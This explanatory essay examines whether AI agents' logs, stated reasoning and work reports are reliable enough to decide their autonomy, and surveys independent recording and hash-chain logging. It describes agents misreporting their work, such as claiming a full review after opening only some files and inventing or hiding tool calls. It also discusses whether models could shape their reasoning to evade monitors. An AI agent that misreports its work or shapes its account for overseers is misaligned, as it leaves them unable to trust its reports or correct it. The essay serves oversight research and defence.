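# Can logs and instructions make an AI agent's account of its own reasoning trustworthy enough to decide how much autonomy it gets?

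## The question, and what an agent's trail consists of

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as a file reader, a command line, a web browser or an email account. Agents now work for long stretches while nobody watches the individual steps, and somebody still has to decide how much they may do without asking first. That person often has little evidence except a written record of the agent's earlier work, part of which the agent wrote. Whether the record is reliable enough to base this decision on depends first on who wrote which part.

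### Agents and harnesses

A language model by itself only produces text. Ordinary software around it, which engineers call the harness, turns some of that text into action. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness is everything except the model.

An agent works in a loop, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) breaks into reasoning, acting and observing. The harness assembles an input from the task, the standing instructions and what has happened so far, and passes it to the model. The model generates text, which may include a tool request, such as one to open a file. The harness checks the request against the agent's permissions, carries it out if they allow it, adds the result to the input and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model's output contains no tool request.

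The model never touches a file or a mailbox directly. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) therefore locates the agent's permissions in the harness, which determines which tools exist, which credentials they carry and whether a command executes. The harness is also the natural place to keep a log, because every request and result passes through it.

### Autonomy decisions

An autonomy decision is a decision to widen, keep or narrow what an agent may do without prior approval. The overseer is the person, organisation or automated system that makes it.

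Most decisions about how much autonomy to give an agent are ordinary. A software team may have an agent that proposes code changes and an engineer who reads each one before merging it into the team's shared code. The team can let the agent merge changes alone. A firm where a clerk sends the customer replies that an agent drafts can let the agent send them itself. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, gives an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action. Such actions made up about 0.8% of the tool calls it sampled. A researcher can also let an agent run experiments overnight, with the same tools but nobody there to interrupt it.

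People often decide how much autonomy to give an agent by habit. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks users to approve each action by default, but they can switch to automatic approval. New users did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as growing trust and a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong, though it allows that some users were just setting the product to their preferences. The data cover one product in late 2025 and early 2026.

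As users approve fewer of an agent's actions, oversight depends more on the record. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks agents by the role left to the user, from operator up to observer, and an observer can only read the activity logs and hit an emergency off switch. Shi and DiFranzo argue that the work of checking then moves into the infrastructure. In 63 public papers and documents on agent systems, they found clear descriptions of monitoring traces in 37, of checkpoint placement in 6 and of an independent validator in 4. Builders may run controls they don't publish, but these counts suggest that logs are much more common than independent checks on them. Meng, Namazov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Making Software Meaningful* that an agent with authority over someone's files and email acts in that person's absence. People must then work out what it did, why, and by what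 right from a record that the agent largely produced.

### Three kinds of entry

The trail is the whole record of a piece of work, made while the work happens. It holds three kinds of entry, which differ in who writes them but can sit in the same file and look much alike.

The action record consists of entries on tool calls, their inputs and their results, written by the harness or another system outside the model, such as the mail server that delivers a message. At best, it is evidence that a particular call happened with particular inputs and returned a particular result. It is much weaker evidence of how the model interpreted that result. For example, an entry can show that a file's contents reached the model, but the model may still have missed the fault on line 20. The record isn't neutral just because it is written outside the model, since the harness belongs to whoever runs the agent.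 The harness's logging also has gaps. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, sometimes refused a model's reply and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal.

Stated reasoning is text the model writes to give reasons for what it does. It includes chain of thought, which is the text a model generates before an answer or an action, and any reasons the instructions tell the agent to log. Overseers want it because a record of actions doesn't include the reasons for them. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes an agent investigating a database failure. In one run, it checks the listener, the process that accepts connections, because it is working through every layer of the system from the top down. In another, it checks the listener because it noticed a telltale code in the error message. The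 tool calls are identical in both runs. Anyone predicting how the agent will handle a different outage needs to know its reason for the check, and only the model's own text gives one. At best, that text is evidence of the considerations that produced the action, but it may show only that the model generated those words at that point in the run.

The work report is the agent's account of what it did and achieved, given at the end of a task or at a handover. The model writes this too, after the fact and for a reader. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) points out that an explanation written for users may serve clarity, policy compliance or persuasion more than fidelity. A short summary of a long job can also leave out the step that mattered. A work report is at best evidence of the result, and only where somebody can check the result.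 Comparing reports from many jobs with the action record also gives evidence of how reliably the agent reports.

### An invented example: 31 files out of 40

Suppose an engineer runs a coding agent on her company's billing system. She tells it to review 40 files for security faults, log its reasons as it goes and report at the end. The agent opens 31 files. Its log entries are sensible. In one, it explains that it started with the refund code because a fault there would cost the most. In its report, it says that it reviewed all 40 files and found two minor faults. The engineer must decide whether to let the agent merge future changes on its own.

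If she reads only the report, she will probably say yes. The logged reasons would make her more confident, because they are good reasons and don't mention the other nine files. She can detect the overclaim only by comparing the report with the action record. An overclaim is a statement in a work report that the agent did something its own action record shows it did not do. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses a test of this kind because it requires no guess about intent. The invented case is close to the paper's real ones, in which just over half of the incomplete reviews came with an explicit claim of completeness.

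The mismatch between 31 and 40 does not show why it occurred. The agent may have lost count, or it may have generated the sentence that usually ends a finished review. It may also have represented the gap somewhere in its computation and left it out of its account. These possibilities have different implications for an agent with merge rights.

### Two starting positions

One view is that a written trail, though flawed, is the best evidence available and far better than none. Vispute and Kadam, who designed a format in which agents log an intent, an observation and an inference at every step, concede that these fields contain only what the agent reports about itself. They list ways this can go wrong, from after-the-fact rationalisation to entries that sound plausible but have no content. They argue that medicine and law also rely on self-reported documents, since doctors write their own case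 notes and judges write their own opinions, and both are foundational for audit. A logged reason also gives a checker something to test. If an agent logs that it is ruling out a network fault, the checker can look in an independent log of its commands to see whether it ran a network check. Vispute and Kadam describe an agent in their own deployment that reported a search in one region while its tool call went to another. The error was discovered because the agent's statement could be compared with the call.

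The alternatives to relying on the trail have problems too. Shi and DiFranzo note that a person who must approve every step soon approves without reading. An overseer who discards the trail still has to decide how much autonomy the agent gets.

This is a strong case for keeping trails, but a weaker one for basing an autonomy decision on them alone. Vispute and Kadam do not claim that much. They defend self-reported reasoning as material for analysing how agents behave across many runs, and most of their own evaluation is still a plan. The comparison with medicine supports keeping records, but it also weakens the case for relying on them alone, because case notes are trusted in a setting where the patient, the laboratory and the next doctor provide other evidence.

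The opposing view is that an agent's account of itself cannot justify giving it autonomy. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, points out that in most current monitoring the agent is both the actor and the source of truth about the actor. When an agent goes wrong, through a bug or because an attacker has planted instructions in something it read, the code that misbehaves also writes the trace. Accounting, law and science have long sought records from independent witnesses. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) calls an audit built on self-reported logs "a narrative, not evidence". Dai and colleagues take their title from the courtroom rule that what a party says about its own conduct does not prove it, and they apply the word "hearsay" even to a record written by the harness alone.

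Both camps accept, at least in outline, that the objection can be met for actions by having a system the agent does not control record what happened. Vispute and Kadam build interceptors for tool calls, and Figuera wants the services that an agent contacts to sign receipts. This remedy does not work for reasons, because a model arrives at them without going through a mail server, file system or other outside system that could record them. Vispute and Kadam say that their interceptors do not make the stated reasons faithful. The disagreement is therefore about how much of an autonomy decision has to rest on reasons.

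### What has to hold before the trail can carry the decision

Deciding how much autonomy an agent gets requires a more specific question than whether its log is trustworthy. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) recommends asking which property a piece of evidence supports, by what mechanism, under which trust assumptions and against which threat. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) similarly requires a claim about an agent to name its policy, its scope, the records that would settle it and the writer of each record. For the engineer with the billing system, the claim is that this agent will merge changes acceptably without her. Eight things have to be true before the agent's trail can support that claim.

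1. The rules and instructions require the right things. If nobody asked for a log of which files the agent opened, silence about nine of them means nothing.
2. The record is complete. Zhao and colleagues construct a teaching case in which an agent's signed log verifies and lists three outgoing emails, while the mail gateway shows four from the same account.
3. The record is unaltered. Ideally it is append-only, meaning that authorised writers can add entries but nobody can change or remove one unnoticed. This is a separate matter from completeness, because a seal protects the entries that exist and has no bearing on the ones that nobody wrote.
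4. The agent's reports match its actions. In the invented case they do not.
5. The stated reasons are the operative ones. Researchers call this faithfulness: the degree to which stated reasoning reflects the computation that produced the action. The entry about the refund code may be true, or it may be what a competent reviewer would be expected to write.
6. A monitor, meaning a person or a model that reads the trail to detect misbehaviour or error, can actually use those reasons. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* treats this as a distinct property, since what one monitor catches another may miss.
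7. The agent gains nothing by shading its account. Once merge rights depend on the log, a log that reads well has a value apart from its accuracy, and so does any training that rewards such logs.
8. Past conduct predicts conduct under wider permission. Reviewing files under supervision is a different job from merging code without it.

These conditions make granting permission much harder to justify than refusing it. Zhao and colleagues sort claims of the form "every action met the policy" into contradicted, supported and undecidable. One authenticated exception is enough to contradict such a claim. To support it, an auditor needs evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and all of those actions must meet the policy.

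The nine files show that even contradicting an agent's report can be difficult. The evidence against the agent is that these files have no matching entries, but Zhao and colleagues require the record that should hold a missing entry to be complete. If the agent opened only 31 files, the record would be the same as if it had opened all 40 and the harness had dropped nine entries. A rule that reads only that record must return the same verdict in both cases. Since the agent's report is false in the first case and true in the second, the only safe verdict is "undecidable". A file server's own access log would distinguish the two cases if the harness cannot write to it.

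The engineer can keep her approval step even if the record doesn't settle what happened, because she doesn't have to prove a fault first. She needs more evidence to remove it. If the agent had opened all 40 files, the file server had confirmed this, and the final report had been accurate, she would have good evidence about what the agent did on one supervised job. She would still know little about whether the logged reasons were the real ones, or about what the agent would merge once she stopped checking.

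## What rules and instructions ask agents to record, and how well agents comply

An agent's records can support a decision about its autonomy only if somebody asked for the right entries. Laws and official guidance specify some of these entries, and the people who run the agent specify the rest in its instructions. The legal requirements mostly cover events, which software can record automatically, but a record of the agent's reasons depends on what the model writes.

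### What governance documents require

In May 2026, scientists, AI companies and government institutes met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety. One of the ten principles in the resulting guidance on agents is auditability, which means that authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions. The guidance tells developers to log inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and outcomes. They are also told to log reasoning traces, including how the agent broke its goal into parts, which plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions.

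A harness can record everything in the first of those lists. Rejected plans can appear only in the model's own text, because they never became tool calls. The influence of retrieved information is harder still to record reliably, since even a sincere entry would be a claim about the model's computation that nobody can check against a log.

Unlike the guidance, which is voluntary, the EU AI Act is binding, but it requires less. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems must be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these logs should help people identify risky situations and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database, the log must show at least when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which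 input data led to a match and who verified the result. The article doesn't mention recording the system's reasons.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. According to the National Law Review, those include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Most systems on the market by those dates will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An agent that reviews billing code would probably fall outside both groups, so its owner would decide what it records.

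Other official requests also focus on events. China's standards committee for cybersecurity tells operators to keep logs of system and user activity. Google's approach to securing agents includes logging intermediate reasoning steps, but only where feasible. The preference for events makes sense, because an inspector can test whether a system records its tool calls, while it is much less clear how to test whether it records its reasons. The Omnibus lets the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, order some operators to explain their systems, but the company and its staff must provide the explanation, rather than the agent.

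### How an instruction to log works

Suppose the engineer with the billing system tells her agent to log its reason before it opens each file. Her instruction takes effect in five steps.

1. The harness puts the sentence into the model's input. It may sit in the system prompt, which is the standing text at the start of every input, or in a context file such as AGENTS.md, which coding tools load at the start of a session.
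2. The model receives it together with everything else in the input: the task, other instructions, the code it has opened and the results of earlier tool calls.
3. The model generates text. The instruction makes a log entry more probable at this point, but it doesn't trigger one in the way that a line of code would.
4. The harness stores the entry, either by saving the model's output or by carrying out a tool call that writes to a log file.
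5. The cycle starts again for the next file, with a longer input in which the instruction is a smaller part.

The entry can fail to appear at step 3 for many reasons, including a conflicting instruction elsewhere in the input. The instruction's position also has some effect. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, tested instructions about working method in several positions and reports 26% compliance when they appeared in a tool's output and 55% when they appeared elsewhere. Wording had about four times as much effect as position.

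### Rules that the harness enforces

An enforced rule is ordinary code that runs after the model proposes an action and before that action is executed. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) includes a system prompt that contains both requests and descriptions of enforced rules. The line "Only claim a test passed if you ran it" is a request, and the model can still make a false claim. Another line says that destructive shell commands will need permission. This describes a check outside the model, which would work just as well if the prompt never mentioned it.

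In Shin's experiment, agents that had a tool for handling many files in one call never read the files one at a time under the default wording. When Shin removed that tool, average compliance rose from 0% to 74.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini went from 0% to 100%, but Llama 3.3 reached only 24%, so removing a shortcut doesn't guarantee compliance.

A harness can also enforce a rule only if its code can detect when the agent breaks it. If an agent has separate tools for reading and editing, the harness can block edits to any file the agent hasn't read. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* also covers agents that have only a command line. For those agents, the harness would have to work out from the text of each command which files the command reads.

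The order of tool calls is fairly easy to check. In an insurance task from *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents in regulated industries, the agent must read a policy summary before it checks whether the person reporting a claim is authorized to do so. Fixed rules check requirements like this, a language model judges those that depend on meaning, and a run must pass both checks. The order comes from the insurer's workflow, not from regulation, so an agent could fail without breaking any law.

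Software can even require an agent to give a reason for breaking a rule. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents break workplace rules in 97 scenarios, and some of its simulated tools let the agent skip a required approval. For example, an agent can release software without the usual check by using an option named "break-glass". Every such option requires the agent to give a reason. This can guarantee that a reason is recorded at the moment of the exception, but the reason may be false, since an agent could enter anything the tool accepts.

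### A full proposal: "Think Before You Act"

In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) propose a complete system in which agents consult rules and log their reasoning before they act. They model it on employees, arguing from organisational psychology that people comply more reliably with rules they have internalised than with rules others enforce.

Before every consequential action, the agent identifies what it intends to do and reviews the rules that apply. The rules come in four layers, covering all agents, the workflow, the agent's role and temporary situations such as an audit. The agent then reasons in writing about whether the action is permissible, and decides to proceed, to correct itself and check again, or to escalate to a person. Whatever it decides, the intended action, the rules, the reasoning and the decision go into an append-only log.

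Ordinary software does some of this by selecting the relevant rules, inserting them into the prompt and copying the finished trace into the log. But Bandara and colleagues' "enforcement block" is prompt text that tells the model to reason before it acts. The central check is therefore an instruction and has the same uncertainty as step 3.

The system was tested on agents that order stock for supermarkets, with seven rules and four scenarios. Each scenario was run ten times with varied wording.

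| What the agent intends to do | Correct decision | Correct runs |
|---|---|---|
| Read sales data | Proceed | 10 of 10 |
| Submit a $45,000 order, where orders above $10,000 need approval | Escalate | 9 of 10 |
| Contact a supplier missing from the approved register | Self-correct | 9 of 10 |
| Replace a supplier during a disruption, when a temporary rule requires human review | Escalate | 10 of 10 |

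The agent made 38 correct decisions out of 40, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 83% to 99% for its success rate, assuming the runs are independent and typical of its work. Bandara and colleagues report perfect precision for escalation because all 19 escalations were warranted. Precision doesn't count missed escalations. The agent should have escalated in 20 runs, but in one of them it failed to refer a $45,000 order to a person.

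The traces were complete in all 40 runs, including the two with wrong decisions. In both, the agent had the correct rules and noted the conflict, but still reasoned its way to the wrong conclusion. An overseer who checked only that each action had a full trace would have passed both runs. The traces did, however, include information that a record of actions alone would lack. When the agent replaced the unapproved supplier with an approved one, the log kept its original intention and the reason for the change, which is the kind of rejected plan that should be recorded under the Singapore guidance.

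The evaluation doesn't support the larger claim that rules inside an agent's reasoning produce more consistent compliance than external enforcement, because no run used external enforcement. It compared the agents only with ones that lacked the reasoning system, and only on speed. The reasoning added an average of 0.65 seconds per action. External enforcement would probably have done well in these scenarios, since a few lines of code can compare an order with a $10,000 limit or look up a supplier in a register.

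The case for the proposal is stronger for rules that need interpretation, because an agent that knows a rule's purpose might apply it to a case the rule's author never foresaw, which fixed code can't do. Bandara and colleagues give the unapproved supplier as an example, but their rule about the register already covers that case explicitly. They also recommend adding a layer of fixed enforcement wherever an application needs certainty.

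### How often agents follow instructions about process

Shin's benchmark, BS-Bench, scores agents on their tool calls instead of their answers. In the main experiment, six models each had to examine 50 files, with ten runs for each of four wordings of the instruction. The table gives compliance rates in percent. An agent complied if it read the files individually.

| Model | "check these files" | "do NOT batch read" | "as a senior auditor" | "deadline tomorrow" |
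|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 100 | 31 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 93 | 60 | 70 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 62 | 48 |

The column of zeros is better evidence of what these models do by default than of disobedience, because "check these files" doesn't forbid reading them in a batch. Shin emphasises the column and treats it as a broken promise, since Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten sessions and followed it in none. The results for "do NOT batch read" are more relevant to explicit orders, and they range from 0% to 100% across the models. Mentioning a deadline made every model read more carefully, which is strange because a deadline is a reason to hurry. Someone writing an instruction couldn't have predicted these results from its wording. All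 six models date from 2025 or earlier, so the individual figures are weak evidence about current models.

In a further 900 sessions, Shin compared different process instructions. The models complied 97% of the time when told to record a rationale for each decision, but only 4% of the time when told to find and mask personal data before analysing a document, even though they had no batch tool that might have led them to ignore the instruction. Shin suggests this is because training rewards detailed, helpful text regardless of the order of steps. That fits the results, but no experiment tested it by varying the reward.

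The 97% is encouraging, but it measures only whether a rationale accompanies each decision. An agent that wrote a plausible sentence every time would score as well as one that gave its actual reasons. The gap between the 97% and the 4% also suggests that logged reasons are a poor indicator of whether an agent followed the rest of its procedure.

Shin offers two theorems to explain the gap between words and actions. The first assumes that training rewards only a model's text, while the user also cares about its behaviour. Shin is right that models that behave differently can then earn the same maximum reward, so the reward doesn't favour the behaviour the user wants. But Shin's conclusion that a gap is inevitable doesn't follow, because a reward that doesn't depend on behaviour doesn't favour bad behaviour either. Developers can also reward agents for what they do, not just for what they write.

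The second theorem applies the data processing inequality from information theory, under which no analysis of an observation can extract information the observation doesn't contain. Someone who reads only the text can at best estimate E[*b* | *y*], the expected behaviour given that text. No reader, human or machine, can recover the remainder, *b* − E[*b* | *y*]. The theorem doesn't determine the size of this remainder, but in Shin's test it was large. Nine people who read only the agents' text recognised none of the 15 compliant sessions. Language models judging the same text averaged 40% to 53% accuracy, compared with about 33% for guessing among three categories. Scoring from the tool-call log was at least 95% accurate.

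A single message correcting the agent restored compliance in all 30 sessions under the default wording. But someone has to notice the failure first, and they need the log to do that.

Ordinary software projects show a similar split between instructions that work and instructions that don't. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, collected 621 versions of context files and 6,541 commits (saved sets of code changes) that agents made while those files applied. They used a language model to write a small test script for each instruction, then ran the scripts on the commits. They could check 2,053 instructions this way. Mean compliance was 59.8%, but agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every relevant commit and 37.3% in none.

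These figures are rough. Half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits, which makes an all-or-nothing result likely. But when Voria and colleagues kept only instructions with at least five relevant commits, about 86% were still at one extreme or the other. Errors in the scripts are a bigger problem. In a manual check of 94 scripts, only 71.3% correctly implemented their instruction. Some were too strict, which lowers the average, and many returned a pass when they found nothing to test, which raises it.

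The instructions excluded from the study matter as much for log design as those it included. "Run the linter", for example, tells an agent to use a program that checks code for common faults. The instruction is clear, but the finished files don't show whether the agent obeyed it, so an overseer who cares about such steps needs a record of the tool calls. The study also can't show whether an agent's compliance fades during a long task, because it covers only what the agent finally committed.

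*AgentLens* (2026) evaluates coding agents from reviews of their whole runs. At least 15 of 32 reviews reported problems such as merged steps, edits before approval or a failure to stop at a mandatory checkpoint. One agent jumped from step 2 of its instructions to step 8. At least nine reviews noted incomplete preparation or reporting, including final summaries that left out required items. Skipping work is a different failure from misreporting it. Smyth and colleagues examined a review of mathematical proofs in which Claude Opus 5 opened only 87 of 240 files, but its report disclosed most of the gap.

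### Instructions about the chain of thought

The logged reasons in these studies are part of an agent's output. Models respond very differently when instructions apply to their chain of thought instead. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes a test of 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task paired an existing benchmark problem with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters, avoiding certain words relevant to the problem or adding a given word to every sentence. The best model complied 15.4% of the time and the worst 0.1%.

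The chains of thought often included a remark that the model was breaking the instruction and then continued to break it, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the low scores. Larger models did somewhat better. Compliance fell when models reasoned for longer. It also fell more than tenfold in one small open model during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results. Telling models that somebody was monitoring their reasoning raised compliance only slightly.

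An overseer therefore can't rely on a prescribed format for the chain of thought. If the engineer told her agent to begin each line of its private reasoning with the number of the rule it was applying, and the agent resembled these models, it would ignore the format in most of its reasoning. She couldn't tell from a missing number whether the agent had considered the rule. She would get much better compliance with a separate log field, since Shin's models recorded a rationale 97% of the time and the supermarket agents produced a complete trace in every run.

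Models' difficulty in following instructions about their chain of thought also makes it more useful as evidence. A model that can't keep a word out of its reasoning when a user asks will probably also struggle to keep out signs of a plan that a monitor would object to. Log fields lack this protection because models write what the instruction asks for. They therefore give the overseer tidier and more complete reasons than the chain of thought does, but the model can more easily shape those reasons for a reader.

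OpenAI attaches caveats to the reassuring finding that models have poor control over their reasoning. Following a user's formatting instructions is only a proxy for hiding a harmful plan, and a model may control some features of its reasoning better than the ones tested. OpenAI doesn't know why control is so poor or whether it will stay that way, and said it would report the measure for new models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. A developer who rewarded models for well-formatted reasoning might get a more orderly record, but the models could learn to shape their reasoning for whoever reads it. OpenAI has committed not to apply such pressure directly to the chains of thought of its most advanced reasoning models.

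## How to make a record that the agent neither writes alone nor can revise

An agent that follows every logging instruction still produces only its own account of its work. Software outside the model can record the same work independently, so an overseer can compare the two records. She can then store both in a way that exposes later changes. A system can have independent recording without this kind of storage, or the storage without independent recording.

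### Recording the work twice

Vispute and Kadam, who work at Oracle, combine an agent's own log, which they call the Agent Execution Record, with three independent records. In the database investigation described earlier, the agent's entry for its first step contains an intent (check the database's network name to rule out a network fault), the tool call, an observation (the name leads to all three expected addresses) and an inference (the name isn't the problem, so check the listeners next). The agent fills in these fields as it works because, they argue, nobody can reliably reconstruct them afterwards.

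The tool call in this entry is also self-reported. The agent might name the wrong tool or leave a call out. Three interceptors therefore record what happens without relying on the model:

- A wrapper surrounds each tool server, a small program that gives the agent access to a tool. The wrapper passes messages through in both directions and logs every request and response. The agent can't tell it from the real server.
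- A trap in the command shell logs each command, with its arguments and the time, before the shell runs it.
- A background process logs every file that appears, changes or disappears in the agent's working directories.

The three logs overlap because none of them covers everything. If the agent starts a Python script from the command line, the shell log contains the command but not the script's changes to files, which the file watcher records. The agent can read all three logs but can't write to them.

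After the session, a program called the reconciler compares the agent's steps with the interceptor logs. It looks for calls with no matching step, which suggest that the agent hid an action, and for steps with no matching call, which suggest that it invented one. It also checks whether the tool names and inputs match. Checking the inputs catches errors that comparing tool names alone would miss, such as the wrong search region mentioned earlier, where the agent reported Montreal but sent "region=Ashburn".

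The reconciler gives each session a fidelity score between 0 and 1, based on five components: coverage of tool servers, coverage of shell commands, and the rates of matching tools, invented steps and hidden calls. Vispute and Kadam don't explain how to combine them. None is explicitly about inputs, so it isn't clear how much the Montreal error would lower the score. If the score did average in inputs, one wrong region among 200 calls would barely change it, even if that call decided the outcome.

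The score also doesn't cover the final report. If the agent on the billing system accurately logged the 31 files it opened, it could score a perfect 1 and still claim in that report to have reviewed all 40. The engineer would also need to compare the report with the steps.

Vispute and Kadam have not finished their evaluation. They plan to report average fidelity across many investigations, the kinds of mismatch they find, and whether more complex investigations score worse. So far they have presented the Montreal case but none of these figures, so nobody can yet judge how many errors the reconciler misses or how often it raises false alarms.

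Independent software can also create a false record if it logs edits when the agent requests them, because some edits fail. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) examined 45 working sessions with a coding agent on one developer's computer. Of 3,548 edit requests, 40 (1.1%) never received a confirmation of success. The paper's design logs each request and its outcome separately, and displays an edit only after the outcome confirms it.

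Interceptors protect the logs from the agent but still belong to whoever runs it. Dai and colleagues consider that the harness itself may falsify its record. A process outside the harness's control logs every request the harness sends to the model and every reply. One check then finds exchanges missing from the harness's own record, and a reverse check finds entries that the harness invented or rewrote. Both checks follow fixed rules. Just giving a reader the second log did not improve the reader's answers.

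### How a hash chain works

Two logs are useful only if nobody can later change one to match the other. Designers usually guard against this with a hash function, which turns data of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing even one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash can be used to identify the data.

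A hash chain links the entries of a log by calculating each hash from the new entry and the previous hash together:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is entry number *i*, *h*ᵢ is its hash and *H* is the hash function. The first entry has no predecessor, so the chain starts from an agreed value. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses the word "GENESIS" for this value.

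Suppose the billing agent's log had only three entries. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters. The last column gives the hashes a verifier would calculate after somebody changed "refunds.py" to "invoices.py" in entry 1.

| Entry | Original text | Stored hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened refunds.py | 5c1e | 3b84 |
| 2 | Opened tax.py | 90ab | 6ef0 |
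| 3 | Report: reviewed all 40 files | d27f | 18c9 |

The verifier calculates 3b84 for entry 1 but finds 5c1e in the log, which shows that something has changed. If the tamperer replaces the stored hash with 3b84, entry 2 no longer matches, because its hash depends on the hash of entry 1. The verifier now calculates 6ef0 for entry 2 and finds 90ab. Correcting that hash creates a mismatch at entry 3. To hide one changed word, the tamperer has to recalculate every hash from the changed entry to the end of the log.

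*NovaFabric* (2026), a proposal for sealing records of agent sessions, traces this technique to Haber and Stornetta's 1991 work on timestamping documents. The cryptography is the least doubtful part of these proposals, and it takes little computing power. Khan and K S checked a chain of 42,398 events, about five months of one developer's agent use, in 0.34 seconds on a laptop. The log took up 15.2 megabytes, a fifth the size of the raw transcripts. Much of that reduction comes from leaving out messages, reasoning and file contents.

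Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, measured the delay for each event in a more elaborate system, using mostly synthetic data. The median was 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for plain logging, and each event used 512 bytes instead of 272. About one event in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds because the system sealed a batch at that point. These delays are usually unimportant compared with the time a tool call takes to read a file or contact a server.

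### Rewritten logs and missing endings

Hashing is so fast that someone who controls the whole log can change an entry, recalculate all the later hashes in under a second and present a chain that passes verification. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, states that the system's log has this limit. The chain reveals accidental damage and tampering by people with restricted access, but not a rewrite by an administrator. Mixing a secret key into each hash stops a forger who can write to the log but doesn't have the key, though an operator with both the key and write access can still rewrite everything.

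Somebody can remove entries from the end of the chain without calculating anything. If they delete entry 3 from the table, entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain that ends in 90ab, which looks exactly like the log of an agent that stopped after two steps. The work report usually comes last, so a bare chain gives the least protection to the entry that an overseer is most likely to read.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these weaknesses by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain exposed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing only the one at the final event in each case. It exposed every change of order but no forks, in which an operator keeps two histories with the same beginning and shows them to different people. The results for edits and deletions apply only if the tamperer leaves the later hashes unchanged, because someone who recalculated them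 would pass every check a bare chain allows.

### Anchors and Merkle trees

To prevent a rewrite, the operator has to anchor the log, which means giving the latest hash to an outside party. If the engineer's firm deposits d27f and the number of entries each evening, it can't later present a different or shorter log without contradicting the deposit. The outside party doesn't need to see the log, since the hash is enough for the comparison. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that without an outside party, even an append-only log depends on trust in its operator.

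The choice of outside party depends on who might dispute the record. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. Two organisations that agree on an auditor can use a timestamping service or a shared public log. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a public blockchain only when the parties haven't agreed in advance on anyone to trust. The engineer is deciding about her own firm's agent, so she probably doesn't need a public blockchain.

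Anything written since the last anchor is still exposed to tampering, so operators have to decide how often to pay for a new one. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated the cost of anchoring 100,000 events arriving at one per second. The cheaper network in the table processes transactions separately and settles them on Ethereum in batches.

| Events per anchor | Longest exposed period | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a cheaper network |
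|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The estimates combine measured computing use with assumed prices, which fluctuate. An operator could delay an anchor to gain time to change the record, so someone has to check that anchors arrive on schedule.

To check a single entry in a plain chain, the verifier needs all the entries between it and the anchor. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. With eight entries, this takes three rounds of pairing. To prove that entry 3 belongs to the log, the operator supplies that entry and three hashes: one for entry 4, one for entries 1 and 2 together, and one for entries 5 to 8. The verifier combines them and compares the result with the anchored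 root.

Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design by Crosby and Wallach that needs a 3-kilobyte proof for a log of 80 million events. Certificate Transparency, the public log of certificates that websites use to prove their identity, already uses hash trees for billions of certificates and provides proofs that the log has not forked. Modest hardware can also handle them. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) reports processing over 130,000 entries per second, with less than 5 megabytes of memory at 100,000 records.

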